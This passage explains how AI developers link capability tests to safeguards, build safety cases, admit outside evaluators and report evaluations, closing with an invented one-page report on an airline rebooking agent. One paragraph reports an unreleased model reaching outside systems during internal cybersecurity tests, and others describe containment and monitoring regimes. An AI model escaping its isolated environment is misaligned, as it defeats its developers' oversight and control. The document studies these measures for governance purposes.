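
Several leading developers have written policies that link test results to safeguards. A *capability threshold* describes an ability that would require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees these decisions.

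OpenAI first applied the Critical level in 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might reach this level for cybersecurity. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it did. According to OpenAI, a model at this level, given suitable tools and access, can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing the individual steps.

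This explanation covers tools, targets and autonomy but gives no success rate. Omitting one is reasonable for a dangerous ability, since an attacker needs only one success. But without it, outsiders cannot tell how close an earlier model came, or whether another evaluator would have reached the same conclusion from the same results.

A developer also has to allow for models improving between tests. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it sets an alert threshold below each level, so that a warning comes before a model is likely to reach that level.

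The pace of progress determines how long such a margin lasts. If a danger would begin at a time horizon of 20 hours and the current model's horizon is 2.5 hours, three doublings remain. These would take 21 months at the seven-month doubling time that METR found in 2025, but less than 11 months at the 3.6-month doubling time reported in November 2026. At the faster pace, if a company tests only once a year, its models could cross the threshold between tests.

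METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments that the companies' policies share. These include stopping development if a dangerous ability appears before the company has suitable safeguards, eliciting a model's full capabilities, and testing at stated times. METR stresses that each policy is different.

Anthropic's policy shows how much such commitments can change. The first version, in 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets out recommendations for the industry, a roadmap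 for Anthropic's safety work, and rules for *risk reports* and their review by outsiders.

With a fixed rule, everyone knows in advance what a given result will lead to and can easily see if the company breaks the rule. A risk report can weigh many kinds of evidence, which is useful when no single test is decisive, but it leaves more to the company's judgement. Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to keep what had worked in the old policy, correct its shortcomings and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Readers of the risk reports will be able to judge whether the decisions are more transparent, but it is harder to know whether Anthropic would have decided differently under the old rule.

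### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already rely on them. The airline could write one for the claim that its agent will not destroy the reservation records:

1. The agent's account has no permission to delete records. Two engineers tried 50 ways of getting around this and failed.
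2. If the agent damaged records by changing them, the system would stop it after 20 unusual changes.
3. If the stop failed, the airline could restore the records from an hourly backup that the agent can't reach. Staff have practised this.

A critic can look for a weakness in each part. The engineers may have missed a 51st way, and an attack on the agent might disable both the permissions and the stop. If each of the three defences failed independently once in a thousand attempts, all three would fail together once in a billion. But the probability of all three failing together could be close to one in a thousand if one stolen password could disable them all. A safety case therefore has to show that the defences don't share a weakness, and success rates alone can't show this.

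OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any large reinforcement learning run on a leading model. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI treats that as an aspiration because each new level of capability adds complexity, which makes a rigorous safety case harder to build than in aviation.

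Events that summer had shown why tests before release were not enough. An unreleased OpenAI model had reached outside systems during internal cybersecurity tests. OpenAI postponed its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI concluded that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

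OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November 2026, sets out different defences for each stage of a model's life. During research, OpenAI contains models in isolated environments. When its staff use a model, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. After release, OpenAI also has to protect against misuse by outsiders. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI now monitors most internal and external uses, including every internal use that involves tools. Evidence that is sufficient for one stage may not be sufficient for the next, just as the airline might let an agent draft changes before letting it make them.

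### Who checks the companies' conclusions

The developer usually chooses the tests, runs them and interprets the results, although a delayed release costs it money. Outside evaluators can reduce this conflict of interest if they have enough access. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work inside the company to assess its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models.

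OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that. OpenAI presents it as a first phase, with procedures for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. The publication rules probably matter most to outsiders, because an assessor who finds a problem but can't publish it can only warn the company.

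Some evaluators, such as SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, also publish reports on their assessments independently of the developers.

Companies also differ widely. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades developers on safety, put OpenAI first for risk assessment because it runs a broader range of tests and works with various outside testers. Anthropic had the highest overall grade, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and its grades depend on its reviewers' judgement, but a published ranking gives companies a reason to disclose more.

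### What reporting standards require

Outsiders can judge a company's conclusion only if the company publishes how it tested. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, and produced 28 reporting criteria in six groups.

| Group | Examples of what a report should state |
|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | Who might misuse the ability and how, which scores would rule it out, and a sample question |
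| Test and grading | Number of questions, how the grader works, and how often graders agree |
| Elicitation | Exact model version, active safeguards, prompts and tools |
| Model's results | Average or best score, uncertainty, number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Comparison | How people did on the same test, or why the developer has no human score |
| Interpretation | Overall conclusion, what would have changed it, and any disagreements |

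A report earns one point for a criterion it fully meets and half a point for one it partly meets. The information must be in the report itself, even if the test's original paper already contains it. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body and include a statement from that body in the report.

The score measures only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could describe a badly designed test in full and still meet every criterion. The full description would at least let readers see that the test was bad.

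NIST's guidance covers a wider range of tests. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced it as a draft in January 2026, for anyone who runs automated tests of language models and agents. The draft's three parts cover choosing tests that fit the purpose, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The practices are voluntary, and NIST acknowledges that automated tests can't meet every purpose. A separate NIST report on statistics used results from 22 AI models on three well-known tests to show that a more detailed statistical model often measures the uncertainty of a score more precisely than common methods.

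*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), starts with the decision the reader has to make. It asks evaluators to state why they ran the test and which uses it should inform, then to document the metrics, data and procedure.

Standards written for question-and-answer tests leave out much of what matters for an agent. McCaslin and colleagues' checklist includes the number of runs and the uncertainty, but not pass^k, the severity of failures or human help during a task. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the researchers who proposed the twelve reliability metrics told NIST that their findings were directly relevant to the draft.

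### How far published reports comply

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the criteria to three reports from spring 2025. The counts below include criteria that a report only partly met. The totals differ because some criteria don't apply to every test.

| Model report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
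| OpenAI's o3 | ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures) | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI's o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | Best-documented test | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best-documented tests | 5 of 19 |

Taken together, the three reports at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria, so each company could have improved its report by copying the others. But none met the remaining seven. None included a sample question, a full account of the elicitation, or a concrete statement of which results would have changed the conclusion.

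The missing details could change how a reader understood the results. OpenAI's report gave o3 and its predecessor o1 the same score, 59%, on a virology test in which the model had to pick one correct answer, so readers would have thought that the new model was no better at virology. The test's makers recommend a harder version, in which the model has to find all the correct answers. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

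Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the model scored higher on three of the six tests and about the same on the others. The virology comparison is unfair to the humans, who had taken the harder version of the test.

These figures are a poor guide to current reports. All three predate the standard, which the same researchers helped write, and Reed and colleagues think reports have become more detailed over time. The researchers also chose companies that already disclosed a lot, while some others had published no report on their main model.

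Developers have reasons to leave out details, since a sample question might help someone build a weapon and a description of the elicitation might help competitors. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, proposes in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* that developers publish the main findings, the results of public tests and the study's limitations, share detailed methods only with trusted organisations, and keep specific weaknesses of a model private. Reed and colleagues reply that a developer can black out the dangerous parts of a question and have an independent body confirm that the elicitation was thorough. These answers seem sufficient for most of the missing details. Neither the weapons risk nor competition explains why a company would omit human scores that a test's makers have already published.

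### A report on one page

The airline has now improved its agent and wants to decide how to use it. The report below is invented, but an evaluator could fill in every line using the methods described so far.

| Rebooking agent 3.1 | Report of 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | The agent changes flights for individual customers who write by email about a single reservation |
| Agent | Model version of 12 October 2026, medium reasoning effort, safeguards on, scaffold 8.2 |
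| Conditions | Copy of the booking system; booking, fare and email tools; no internet; at most 60 actions; one attempt |
| Tasks | 500 requests drawn at random from October's mail, none of them used to develop the agent |
| Success criterion | Right flight and seat in the database, right fee, customer's agreement, and no action beyond the agent's authority |
| Grading | A program checked the records and a model checked the emails. Two clerks reviewed all 38 failures and 100 random successes, and agreed with every verdict |
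| Success rate | 462 of 500, or 92.4% (95% interval: 90% to 94%) |
| Repeat performance | Of 100 requests run five times each, 84 succeeded every time, 12 sometimes and 4 never. pass^5 is 84% (interval: 76% to 90%) |
| Failures | 24 requests passed to a clerk unfinished, at no extra cost; 11 wrong fees, at €40 each on average; 3 wrong flights, at €600 each on average |
| Worst cases | No cancelled tickets or leaked data in 500 runs. The underlying rate is probably below 0.6%, which is not low enough to rely on |
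| Authority | In 60 further requests that only a manager could approve, the agent referred all 60. The underlying rate of violations is probably below 5% |
| Human help | None during the runs; a model played the customer |
| Clerk's check | Costs €3 per change; caught 19 of 20 mistakes planted for the test |
| Permitted use | Requests of the kind tested, with a clerk approving each change before it takes effect. The agent's account can't cancel tickets or open other customers' records |
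| Not covered | Groups, phone calls, days with mass cancellations, and faults in the booking system |
| Test again | After any change to the model, scaffold, tools or fare rules, and by 1 March 2027 at the latest |

The costs determine the permitted use. A clerk's normal work on a request costs €12, so the agent saved €5,544 on its 462 successes. Without checks, the 14 mistakes would have cost €2,240, leaving an average saving of €6.60 per request. Checking the 476 requests that the agent finished raises the average saving to about €8, assuming one mistake in 20 goes undetected.

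The difference is small, but the estimate without checks is much less certain. Three wrong flights in 500 could mean an underlying rate from 0.2% to 1.7%. At 1.7%, with the other rates unchanged, the unchecked agent would lose the airline a little money, while the checked one would still save more than €7.50 per request. A larger test might justify dropping the check for some kinds of request.

To find out whether the same model could help someone break into its booking system, the airline would need a different report, based on strong elicitation and pass@k. The evaluator would also state beforehand which result would lead her to call the model dangerous.

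"The model can do this" is true of the rebooking agent, of the earlier version that would have lost the airline money without checks, and even of an agent that had succeeded once in 500 runs. A manager who had only that sentence might let the agent work alone overnight, or give it a school group of 40 on the day of a storm. With the report, she would know that the airline has never tested the agent on groups or storms, and that a clerk has to approve its changes.
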